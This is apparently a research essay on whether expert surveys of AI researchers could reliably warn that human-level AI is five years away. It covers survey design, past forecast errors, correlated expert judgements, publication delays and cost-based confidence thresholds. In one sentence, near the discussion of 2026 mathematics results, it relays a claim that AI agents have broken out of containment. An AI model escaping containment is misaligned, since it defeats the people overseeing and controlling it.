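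The appeal of this approach is that people report on something they know well, and nobody has to name a date that might look silly. In general, if a researcher has worked in a field for T years and thinks it covered a fraction f of the distance in that time, the time remaining at the same pace is

T × (1 − f) ÷ f

AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2023 and got 19 years, a small fraction of Hanson's figure. The median respondent had worked in their area for only five years. For such a respondent, an estimate of 19 more years implies that the field covered about 21% of the distance in those five years.

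Some of the difference must reflect real progress, since deep learning transformed most of these subfields between the two surveys. Some may come from who answered, because new researchers tend to join fast-moving areas, whereas someone looking back over 20 years also remembers the slow periods. Both surveys also rely on each respondent's own idea of what human-level ability in, say, computer vision would involve.

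The extrapolation has two errors with opposite effects. It assumes a constant pace, but 60% of the 2023 respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% said it had progressed faster in the first half, so the estimated date is too late. But the date for a typical subfield is too early for human-level AI in *every* field, which depends on the slowest one.

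For the five-year threshold, the question is more useful as a cross-check than as a forecast. At a constant pace, a field will reach human level within five years only if f, the share of the distance it has covered during a researcher's T years of experience, is at least T ÷ (T + 5). That is 50% for a researcher with five years' experience and 80% for one with 20. Researchers who report much less than that but still expect human-level AI within five years must expect progress to speed up sharply. They may be right, especially if AI is taking over the research, but the survey should include a question about their reasons.

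### Forecasting what a panel will say

Another indirect approach is to ask experts what other experts will conclude. An organiser can eventually score the answers by counting how a panel votes, even if people are still arguing in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. But the answers are easy to misread, as the Forecasting Research Institute discovered in November 2025.

In the first wave of LEAP, panellists read three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid one, AI could outcompete any human software engineer and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer prize. The institute then asked them to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched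 what had happened. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) initially raised a different objection, that even the slow scenario was ambitious and respondents had no option below it. Bouchard worried that this would pull their expectations upwards. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that a scenario could be the best match even if progress fell short of it, and agreed to add "best matching" to the results. Murphy said some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

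Six days after the original post, Bouchard added a more damaging criticism. The panellists had predicted shares of a vote, and a share of a vote isn't a probability. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

A hypothetical expert shows how far apart the numbers can be. She gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average forecast of the vote share is

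0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

but the share she thinks most likely is 10%. An honest answer could be 10% or 26% depending on how she understood the question, and neither is her probability of rapid progress.

Murphy at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, but by 2 December the institute had corrected the report. *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post, now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists "will say the world most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. The correction can't show how the panellists understood the question. At least one later admitted misreading it, and if the people who wrote the report could confuse a vote share with a probability, other panellists probably did too.

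LEAP's spring 2026 question is much clearer, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. But the event being forecast is still a vote on whether AGI already exists. An expert-consensus threshold requires the panel to agree that AGI is coming, which should happen years before they agree that it has arrived.

LEAP's median date of 2050 estimates when the argument over whether AGI exists will be mostly settled. A reader can't subtract five years from it to find out when most computer scientists will agree that AGI is five years away. Experts might agree in 2030 that AGI is less than five years away and be wrong. They might be right, but then spend a decade arguing about whether the new system meets the definition. They might also never agree that AGI is coming and recognise it only once it is on sale.

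To forecast that date, the institute would have to ask when most panellists will first give AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving within five years. Shah's 2020 forecast of when researchers would share safety concerns also predicted a future majority opinion. A planner could use the answer to decide how soon to have the response ready, but it wouldn't replace the count itself, because a panel that only predicted its own opinion would have no reason to look at AI.

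### What colleagues seem to think

In the 2016 ESPAI, more than half of those who answered the question thought they disagreed little with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. In 2023, 44% of 671 respondents said they disagreed "Not much", 46% said "A moderate amount" and 10% said "A lot". Yet the middle 70% of those who gave years in the 2023 survey put a 50% chance of HLMI anywhere from seven to 50 years away.

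These figures don't prove that researchers badly misjudge one another. The 44% might be the people whose dates were closest to the median, in which case they were right to think they were typical. The result is worrying only if people who said seven years, or 50, also thought they were typical. AI Impacts could check this by comparing each person's date with their answer about disagreement.

If researchers do misjudge their colleagues, the threshold becomes less reliable, because people often adjust what they say to fit what they think others believe. Suppose a professor privately thinks that human-level AI is five years away but assumes that her colleagues expect it in 30. She may say 15 to avoid looking gullible. If most of her colleagues do the same, a majority could privately agree on five years, and the survey meant to detect that agreement would miss it. People in a smoke-filled room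 can mislead each other in a similar way, when each hides their alarm because the others look calm.

Social pressure can also shorten forecasts, because people at a company trying to build AGI may be embarrassed to answer 40 years. Pooling answers from the two workplaces could then produce a median that looks reasonable even though pressure had shifted both sets of answers. An experiment could measure the effect of social pressure by telling a random half of respondents that their forecasts will appear under their names and promising the others anonymity. If the two halves gave the same answers, organisers would not need to worry about embarrassment distorting the forecasts.

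Employers also have a financial interest, and company leaders have given some of the earliest dates. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Their financial interest doesn't make these forecasts wrong, though. Todd found that company leaders were mostly the only group to have been too optimistic over his 18-month period, and only slightly. What they expected in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

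Among LEAP's experts, working in industry made little visible difference. *Introducing LEAP* compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, and 32 of the 408 comparisons show a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess would be surprising if the comparisons were independent, but the same people appear in many of them. The institute's conclusion that the groups largely agree seems fair. But the comparisons are weak evidence about the companies with the most at stake, because only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked at one of the five leading companies.

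### Sharing reasons

Asking a question in several ways shows how much the wording matters, but to become better informed, experts have to learn what the others know. The easiest way to start is to have them write down their reasons. LEAP collected 1.7 million words of written reasons in its first three waves. These also reveal misunderstandings. One panellist who favoured the moderate scenario for 2030 explained that it already sounded achievable with 2025 technology, which suggests that the panellist understood the scenario very differently from Bouchard.

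The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, turns this into a procedure. Experts answer separately and anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and invites them to revise. This continues for a few rounds, usually until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment and prevents a famous professor's reputation from adding weight to their argument.

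The feedback can also create uninformative agreement. Someone who learns that the median is 20% may move towards it just because it is the median. The two experts described earlier each reached 25% on separate evidence. If they exchanged only their numbers, they would see that they agree and stay at 25%, but exchanging the evidence should take both to 50%. For a threshold, it is therefore best to circulate the reasons first and withhold the numbers until everyone has revised their estimate.

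The best evidence on whether people would revise their answers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, in an article written with the institute, says that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accuracy and for persuading others. By the end, the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. The gap was widest for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

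Participants blamed the format for some of this. They held their discussions in written comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by then. Another wanted calls to explore the disagreements. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant felt no connection with team members who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". This is a problem for the Delphi method, in which anonymity is meant to make people candid. A reasonable compromise would be to let people argue in person, in small groups, and then give their probabilities in private.

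Slow replies do not fully explain the participants' stubbornness. The people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly often on 45 shorter-term indicators, so their disagreement was mainly about what would happen after the next few years, which no argument or event in 2022 could settle. The five-year threshold should be somewhat easier to discuss, because more of the relevant evidence concerns the near future. Even so, the tournament gives little reason to expect that discussion alone would turn a minority into a majority.

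Organisers can't easily identify the best forecasters and follow them instead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The 2022 tournament scored people on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have had better judgement, or people who hold the common view may find it easier to predict. A threshold that gave more weight to people who scored well on this measure might therefore favour conformists.

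Short-term questions about AI avoid that problem and can still be scored within a year. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes. Experts whose forecasts on such a question are much too low may still be right about human-level AI, but anyone relying on their five-year forecast would want to know about the error.

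### A questionnaire for the threshold

A survey for the five-year rule needs only five items. Respondents would first read the definition of human-level AI proposed earlier, which is a single AI system that can do the jobs of at least 90% of workers in every major occupational group.

1. What is the probability that such a system will exist by 31 December 2031? Please mark a point between 0% and 100%. 0% means you are certain that it won't, and 50% means you think it is as likely as not.
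2. By what year will such a system be 50% likely to exist? You may answer that the probability will never reach 50%.
3. What is the main reason for your answers, and what kind of work do you expect AI to master last?
4. What percentage of the people taking this survey do you think will answer 50% or more to item 1?
5. What is the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that any AI system will complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark by 31 December 2027?

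A random half of respondents would see item 2 before item 1. If someone's answers to the two items conflicted, the software would show both and offer a chance to correct them, but it would keep the original answers so that analysts could still compare the formats. Item 5 would need replacing whenever AI became too capable for the benchmark.

Two weeks later, everyone would receive a selection of the reasons from item 3, without names or numbers, and answer item 1 again in private. The second answers would count towards the threshold, and the organisers would publish the first answers next to them. If a majority appeared only in the second round, readers could look at the reasons sent out between rounds and judge whether they justified the change. This procedure wouldn't stop people from answering tactically once a policy depended on the result.

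Item 4 would show whether researchers know what their colleagues think. If 55% of them gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance by the end of 2031, but the typical guess was that only 20% did, most researchers would learn from the results that they held the majority view.

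## Whether the agreement would come in time

Computer scientists could fail to reach the threshold before human-level AI arrives, reach it too late for anyone to do much, or reach it when human-level AI isn't close. Nobody can measure how often each would happen, because human-level AI hasn't arrived and no survey has found most computer scientists expecting it within five years. But there is indirect evidence from inventors' remarks about how far off their own inventions were, and from the smaller milestones whose dates experts have been predicting since 2016, many of which AI has now passed.

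### Fifty years away, two years before

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky claims that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the people about to build them. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky believes that between those two events Fermi also said useful power from fission was fifty years away, if it was possible at all, but admits that he lost the citation.

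Yudkowsky picked these two cases knowing how soon success had followed, and people tend to forget the engineers who said "fifty years" and were right. He concedes that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was. Two anecdotes can't establish his claim that not seeing how to do something feels much the same fifty years before it happens as two years before, and that an expert's "decades" therefore carries little information either way.

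Experts also sometimes expect technology to advance faster than it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers from its 2022 tournament. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount.

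Yudkowsky's most important point for a majority rule is that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed people are ready, while a majority reflects what the average expert knows. Three months before the first nuclear chain reaction, Fermi could see how to produce it, but most physicists outside the project could not, so a poll of physicists would have given no warning. Yudkowsky adds that some esteemed intellectuals still called heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights flew. News travels faster now, but METR's redacted evidence about Anthropic shows that the best-informed people can still know things that the average expert doesn't.

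### Ten years of survey answers

The first ESPAI, in 2016, asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones, and for several years their forecasts looked excellent. In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the median dates and found that six milestones had come earlier than expected, while six had come late or were overdue. The researchers were exactly right that AI would write a decent high-school history essay by 2023. Their only bad miss was being 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then.

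The 2022 round repeated the questions, and its forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came later, though none could have been late yet because the earliest median date was 2024. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming as early as they did. If each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of coming that early, only about three would be expected to.

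AI had already reached some of the nine milestones when the researchers answered the survey in 2022. For example, a program beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but respondents expected this to happen in 2027. Alexander wondered whether they had suspected a trick question, so he looked at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

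The writer Charles Platt observed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to be about 30 years off. One explanation is that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. In the six years between ESPAI surveys, the median date for a typical milestone slipped by three years, which is halfway between staying fixed and staying the same distance away.

A slipping date can delay agreement for a long time, even when the slipping isn't a mistake, as with the constant-hazard expert. Suppose the median date for human-level AI is 20 years away and slips by half a year every year. The remaining time then shrinks by only half a year annually, so it takes 30 years to fall to five. If the original date was right, the majority would form ten years after the system arrived, though people would presumably revise their forecasts once they noticed it.

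The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also ran in 2022. It asked for probabilities, so its results show how surprised the forecasters should have been. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY a test of reading long passages. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
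|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters did worse than experts on all four, although the institute found the two groups almost equally accurate over the full set of questions. Individuals in both groups were also less accurate than two crude algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

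LEAP's later forecasts were too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives survey results from late 2025 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

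Within 18 days of the opening of LEAP's spring survey, AI had made most of the progress on METR's benchmark of software tasks that LEAP's experts expected by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, so superforecasters do not always expect slower progress than experts.

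### Twenty-eight years early

The largest recorded error is in mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 ESPAI, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, after 21 months rather than 29 years. The 2023 respondents had said 27 years, or 2050, so researchers seem to have become slightly more pessimistic after another year of progress, unless the two figures were calculated differently.

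A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, credits it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with internal Claude models. The proof came 16 months after AI systems had matched the best high-school students at the Olympiad. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, also list the Erdős unit distance conjecture and two problems about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among the major results that AI helped produce in 2026.

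These results also undermine Alexander's favourable grade for the 2016 survey. One of its milestones was proving new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. The 2016 respondents expected that in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037.

LEAP's experts came closer. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Counting help made this an easier target than solving one outright. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had given a Millennium solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

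Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI developments even more than AI researchers did over the 18 months he scored. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

His own forecasts were too slow, and his explanation probably applies to others. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Early in 2025, he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that raising a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as raising it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

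The smallest errors came from company leaders, who can see unreleased models. This fits Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed people. But those leaders also gain from optimism, and when progress speeds up, the most optimistic forecasters will look like good judges. Eighteen months is too short to tell the two explanations apart.

Surprises of this size should lead experts to expect human-level AI sooner, and perhaps they will. The December 2024 answers came before all of the 2026 results. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in academic computer science would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium problems. Both have now happened. He complains of people who now insist that nobody ever doubted AI could do these things, then name some further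 feat that would change their minds. He doesn't estimate how many people do this. If most computer scientists do, agreement will lag behind AI's achievements, however dramatic they are.

### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

Other forecasts of AI held up well. Epoch AI reviewed the survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon, predicted how AI would do in 2025. The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research:

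| Benchmark | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Respondents also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

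People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. A good record of predicting benchmark scores therefore doesn't show whose five-year forecast to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found similarly that, in its tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

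In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the *AI 2027* scenario's figures with events and found that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70% to 90%. At 65%, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years. An error of one year is small next to 28 years, but a scenario has less room for error because it covers a much shorter period than a forecast for 2054.

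People who expected AI to have transformed the economy by now were also too early. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Todd had correctly predicted little effect on jobs and GDP by this point.

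The threshold concerns what AI can do, so human-level AI could be close even if the economy hasn't changed. But an unchanged economy may delay agreement, because a computer scientist who reads about AI proving theorems but sees the same colleagues doing the same jobs has some reason to think human-level AI is far away.

### False alarms

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson says people reasoned at the time that because chess takes intelligence, a machine that could play it could surely do anything.

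Even at the peak of early AI hype, a poll probably wouldn't have found most computer scientists expecting human-level AI within five years. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, dates that peak to between 1956 and 1973, but thinks people commonly exaggerate how extreme its best-known predictions were. Simon's horizon for human-level work was 20 years. In Michie's poll, taken near the end of that period, almost everyone put human-level machines more than 20 years away. The most quotable people in the field were far more confident than the rest, which is a good reason to poll the whole field. However, nobody ran such a poll in 1965, when the results might have been different.

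The threshold's lack of false alarms is weak evidence of its reliability. Human-level AI did not arrive in any five-year period that began between 1956 and 2021, so a threshold that could never be met would also have produced no false alarms.

Expert agreement can work as a warning only if it eventually happens, and the warning will sometimes be wrong. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 50% likely happen half the time. Suppose the median expert is well calibrated and has just reached 50% confidence that human-level AI will arrive within five years. Then half of such warnings will be false, even though nobody made an error. If the required confidence were 10%, nine in ten would be false.

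Many of those alarms would be early rather than baseless. With a constant hazard that gives 50% over five years, half of the remaining cases arrive in the following five, so the system comes within ten years of three alarms in four. But people who had prepared for year five might have given up by then. Hanson worries that if the public hears too much about AI risk before the problem is acute, it will have learned to dismiss the subject by the time it matters.

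Hanson also has a more general argument that "five years away" is improbable, which rests on two premises. The first is that progress comes mostly in small steps. As evidence, he cites the best locomotive available in each year since about 1800, whose performance improved fairly smoothly, and academic citations, of which the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share. The second is that nobody knows how much work is left. If the work takes 200 years in total and we are equally likely to be at any point in it, the chance that we are in the last five years is 5 in 200, or 2.5%.

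A single great leap with a 1-in-200 chance each year would also give about 2.5% over five years. The chances in the two cases differ once you know how far the field has come. AI research was 63 years old in 2019, counting from 1956. If it had come halfway by small steps, finishing in five years would have required almost 13 times the previous pace. If everything depended on one leap, there would be no halfway point and the chance would stay at 2.5%. Hanson thought experienced researchers could tell that the field was not nearly there, so he believed the true figure was even lower.

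This argument is a sound starting point and a useful check on anyone too impressed by a demonstration, but it applies to a randomly chosen year. Someone who repeated it every year of the 200-year journey would be right 195 times, then wrong in each of the last five years, when people needed the warning. Only evidence about how much work remains can show that those years have begun.

Steady progress makes such evidence easier to get. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected experienced workers' evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, over 60,000 evaluations in all. They found little sign of sudden jumps. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend lasts, the success rate will reach 88% to 97% on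 most text-based tasks by 2030.

Hanson seems to be right that progress comes in small steps, but this weakens his other premise, because people who can measure a steady trend have some idea of how much progress is left. They can estimate only part of it, because Mertens and colleagues counted work of minimally sufficient quality and did not include tasks such as installing a kitchen.

### What a thousand votes are worth

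A majority of 1,000 experts would be overwhelming evidence if each had reached a view independently. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 are only about as informative as five independent experts, by the formula given earlier.

Averaging many forecasts reduces error much less when the experts' errors are correlated. Suppose a typical expert is off by a factor of three, so that something they put six years away usually arrives in two to 18 years. If errors were independent, averaging 1,000 experts on a logarithmic scale would reduce the typical error on a five-year forecast to about two months. With a correlation of 0.2, adding more experts would not bring the panel's typical error below a factor of about 1.6 (3 to the power √0.2). When such a panel's combined forecast is five years, the true figure would be about three years or less one time in six, and about eight years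 or more one time in six.

Nobody knows how correlated the errors in forecasts of human-level AI are, but the tournament results suggest they are far from independent. If the four outcomes in the earlier table had been unrelated, the experts' probabilities would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086). More likely, most forecasters underestimated how fast language models would improve, and this shared mistake skewed every answer that depended on the rate of improvement. If so, the results are weaker evidence that the forecasters were incompetent, but their agreement is also less informative.

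Forecasters share only some of their errors, so combining their forecasts can improve accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual ones by roughly one standard deviation, though it was no more accurate than extending the trend.

The experts' reasons are therefore more informative to a survey's reader than the size of the majority. If the number of experts who expect human-level AI within five years rises from 400 to 600 out of 1,000, and the additional 200 all cite the same model release, the increase mostly reflects one new piece of evidence. If they variously cite robotics, their own experiments and the speed of AI research, the increase is much stronger evidence that human-level AI is near.

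### How much of the five years would be left

Suppose that the threshold works as intended. One day the median computer scientist reaches 50%, and the system arrives exactly five years later. The usable time, in months, is

60 − w − d − a

where w is the wait until the next survey, d is the delay before anyone publishes the results, and a is the time it takes to act on them.

ESPAI's history shows how large w and d can get. Six years passed between the first round and the second, longer than the five-year horizon, so the threshold could have been met and the system could have arrived between surveys. The later gaps were about 14 months each. Publication can be quick. Grace (2022) reported the first results of the 2022 round on 4 August, the same summer as the survey. But AI Impacts still listed the results of the December 2024 round as "coming soon" on 31 October 2025. The group appears to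 have uploaded the full report in September 2026, judging by its web address, a delay of about 21 months.

People keep using old figures during such a delay. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasts for RAND in early 2026, the most recent large survey they could cite was from October 2023.

With a yearly survey, the wait between the threshold being met and the next survey is six months on average and twelve at most. Subtracting that wait and a 21-month publication delay from the five years leaves 33 months on average and 27 at worst. If governments then need two years to pass a law and put it into effect, nine months remain on average and three at worst. If the system arrives in half the time the experts expect, it comes 30 months after the threshold is met, when the results, after an average wait, would have been public for three months.

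The subtraction is still too generous, because a 50% chance within five years doesn't mean arrival at the end of year five. The system could come next month. With a constant hazard, the chance that it arrives within t months of the threshold being met is 1 − 2^(−t/60). The table gives the chance that it arrives before the response is in place, using the average wait for each kind of survey:

| | Six months to act | Two years to act |
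|---|---|---|
| Yearly survey, 21 months to publish | 32% | 45% |
| Monthly panel, one month to publish | 8% | 26% |

Publishing the survey results a month sooner would save as much time as passing legislation a month sooner, and it is surely easier. A count of respondents who answered 50% or more needs no curve-fitting, so organisers could release it within days and publish the full paper later. LEAP already surveys its panel monthly.

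If nobody can speed up the survey, the rule could use a longer horizon. With a yearly survey, 21 months to publish and two years to act, a ten-year horizon lowers the chance of being too late from 45% to 26%, the same as for the monthly panel. But people would have to start preparing when the experts still thought human-level AI had an even chance of being more than ten years away.

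## What the threshold could be used for

Whether it makes sense to start that early depends on the action. Drafting a law would waste little if human-level AI turned out to be decades away, but halting a whole industry would waste a great deal. Nobody can choose what share of experts must agree, or how confident they must be, without knowing what will happen once the threshold is met.

### How confident is confident enough?

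Suppose someone has to decide whether to prepare for human-level AI arriving within five years. Let p be the probability that it does, C the cost of preparing needlessly, and L the net loss from failing to prepare when it was needed. Preparing risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and not preparing risks p × L. Preparing is therefore the better choice when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

L is a net loss because it leaves out the money saved by not preparing. Imagine a charitable funder who can spend $1 million on training safety researchers. If human-level AI arrives within five years, the training prevents $10 million of harm, and otherwise it achieves nothing. Then C is 1 and L is 9, so the funder should pay for the training whenever p is above 10%. (The comparison of two panels of ten used the same rule in another form, dividing the cost by the whole loss, which here is 1 ÷ 10.)

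By this standard, requiring most experts to agree that it will happen is far too strict. If every expert put the probability at 45%, none would meet a 50% cutoff for agreement. But a funder who waited would expect to lose 0.45 × $9 million, or about $4 million, while one who paid for the training would expect to waste 0.55 × $1 million, or $550,000.

The rule also works backwards, from a required confidence to the costs that would justify it:

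| Required confidence | When it is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | Being unprepared is nine times as bad as preparing needlessly |
| 25% | Being unprepared is three times as bad |
| 50% | The two mistakes are equally bad |
| 90% | Preparing needlessly is nine times as bad as being unprepared |

Someone who reads "will happen" as 90% and applies it to a cheap precaution has the costs the wrong way round.

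The formula treats the choice as now or never, but a funder who can decide again next year should count only the loss from a year's delay as L. That loss might be almost nothing for buying computers, which arrive in weeks, but large for training researchers, which takes years.

### Resolving a forecasting question

The least demanding use is to settle a bet or a forecasting question, such as "When will most computer scientists first expect human-level AI within five years?" No precaution depends on the answer, so a false yes is about as bad as a false no, and the cost rule gives 50%. "Most" means a required share of more than half. Both numbers matter less here than having a result that nobody can dispute.

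The question should name the survey and use the date on which people answered it rather than the date of publication, which came about 21 months later for the 2024 ESPAI. It also has to allow for the survey stopping, or for human-level AI arriving before a majority ever expects it. The second outcome would be important, so it should have its own answer, separate from "not yet".

A close result causes more trouble. If 495 of 1,000 respondents agree, six more would make a majority, and any of those six could have bet on the result. Organisers can avoid this by asking forecasters to predict the percentage who will agree and scoring them on how far off they were. Forecasters then have to remember that they are predicting a share of votes, not a probability, which LEAP's panellists found difficult.

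### Guiding one person's or one funder's plans

A person making their own plans doesn't need a required share of experts to agree, because they have nobody else to persuade. If they have no reason to trust some experts more than others, they can compare the experts' mean probability with their own value of C ÷ (C + L).

In the combined ESPAI forecast of October 2023, HLMI had already passed the funder's 10% threshold but full automation of labor had not, so a funder who cared about full automation would have kept the money. A funder waiting for a majority of experts to reach 50% confidence would not have acted in either case.

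Other plans require very different levels of confidence. Suppose a student is considering leaving a five-year doctorate for a job in AI safety. If she leaves and human-level AI doesn't arrive within five years, she loses three units of whatever she values. If she stays and it does arrive, she loses two. The confidence she needs to justify leaving is therefore 3 ÷ (3 + 2), or 60%. The forecast that justifies the funder's grant is far too low to justify leaving, so the same person could consistently fund the grant and advise her to stay.

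A large funder can often do without a threshold. It can move 5% of its budget when p is 10% and 20% when p is 30%, so no single survey result changes its spending very much.

### Triggering a policy

A policy binds people who disagree with it, which is a reason to require a majority of experts even when the mean of their estimates would be a better guide to the odds. A government can defend "more than half of the experts" in public more easily than an average that a few very confident people may have raised. But the experts in that majority should only need to be as confident as the measure requires. That is 10% for a planning exercise with the funder's ratio of costs, and 50% for a year-long halt to the largest training runs, which might cost as much as it saved.

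Lawmakers who want to be more careful would usually do better to raise the required confidence than the required share. Raising the share to two thirds or more gives the most sceptical third of the field a veto, whatever evidence has convinced everyone else. Raising the required confidence means that stronger evidence is needed, without giving any one group's doubts the most weight.

### Existing rules that rest on expert judgement

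OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a commitment much like the five-year rule. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If the yearly chance of success is constant, an even chance within two years corresponds to an 82% chance within five, so this trigger is much stricter than a 50% chance within five years.

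The charter doesn't specify whose estimate counts, and leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". It may also fail in a close race, which is the situation it was written for. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and three companies are equally likely to be first. Each company then has a 20% chance of building it first. If that is what "success" means, nobody has to step aside.

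The commitment's status is now unclear. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview about the company's restructuring, reports that the commitment survived it, and the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But the five principles Altman (2026) set out for the company in *Our principles* don't include the commitment, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

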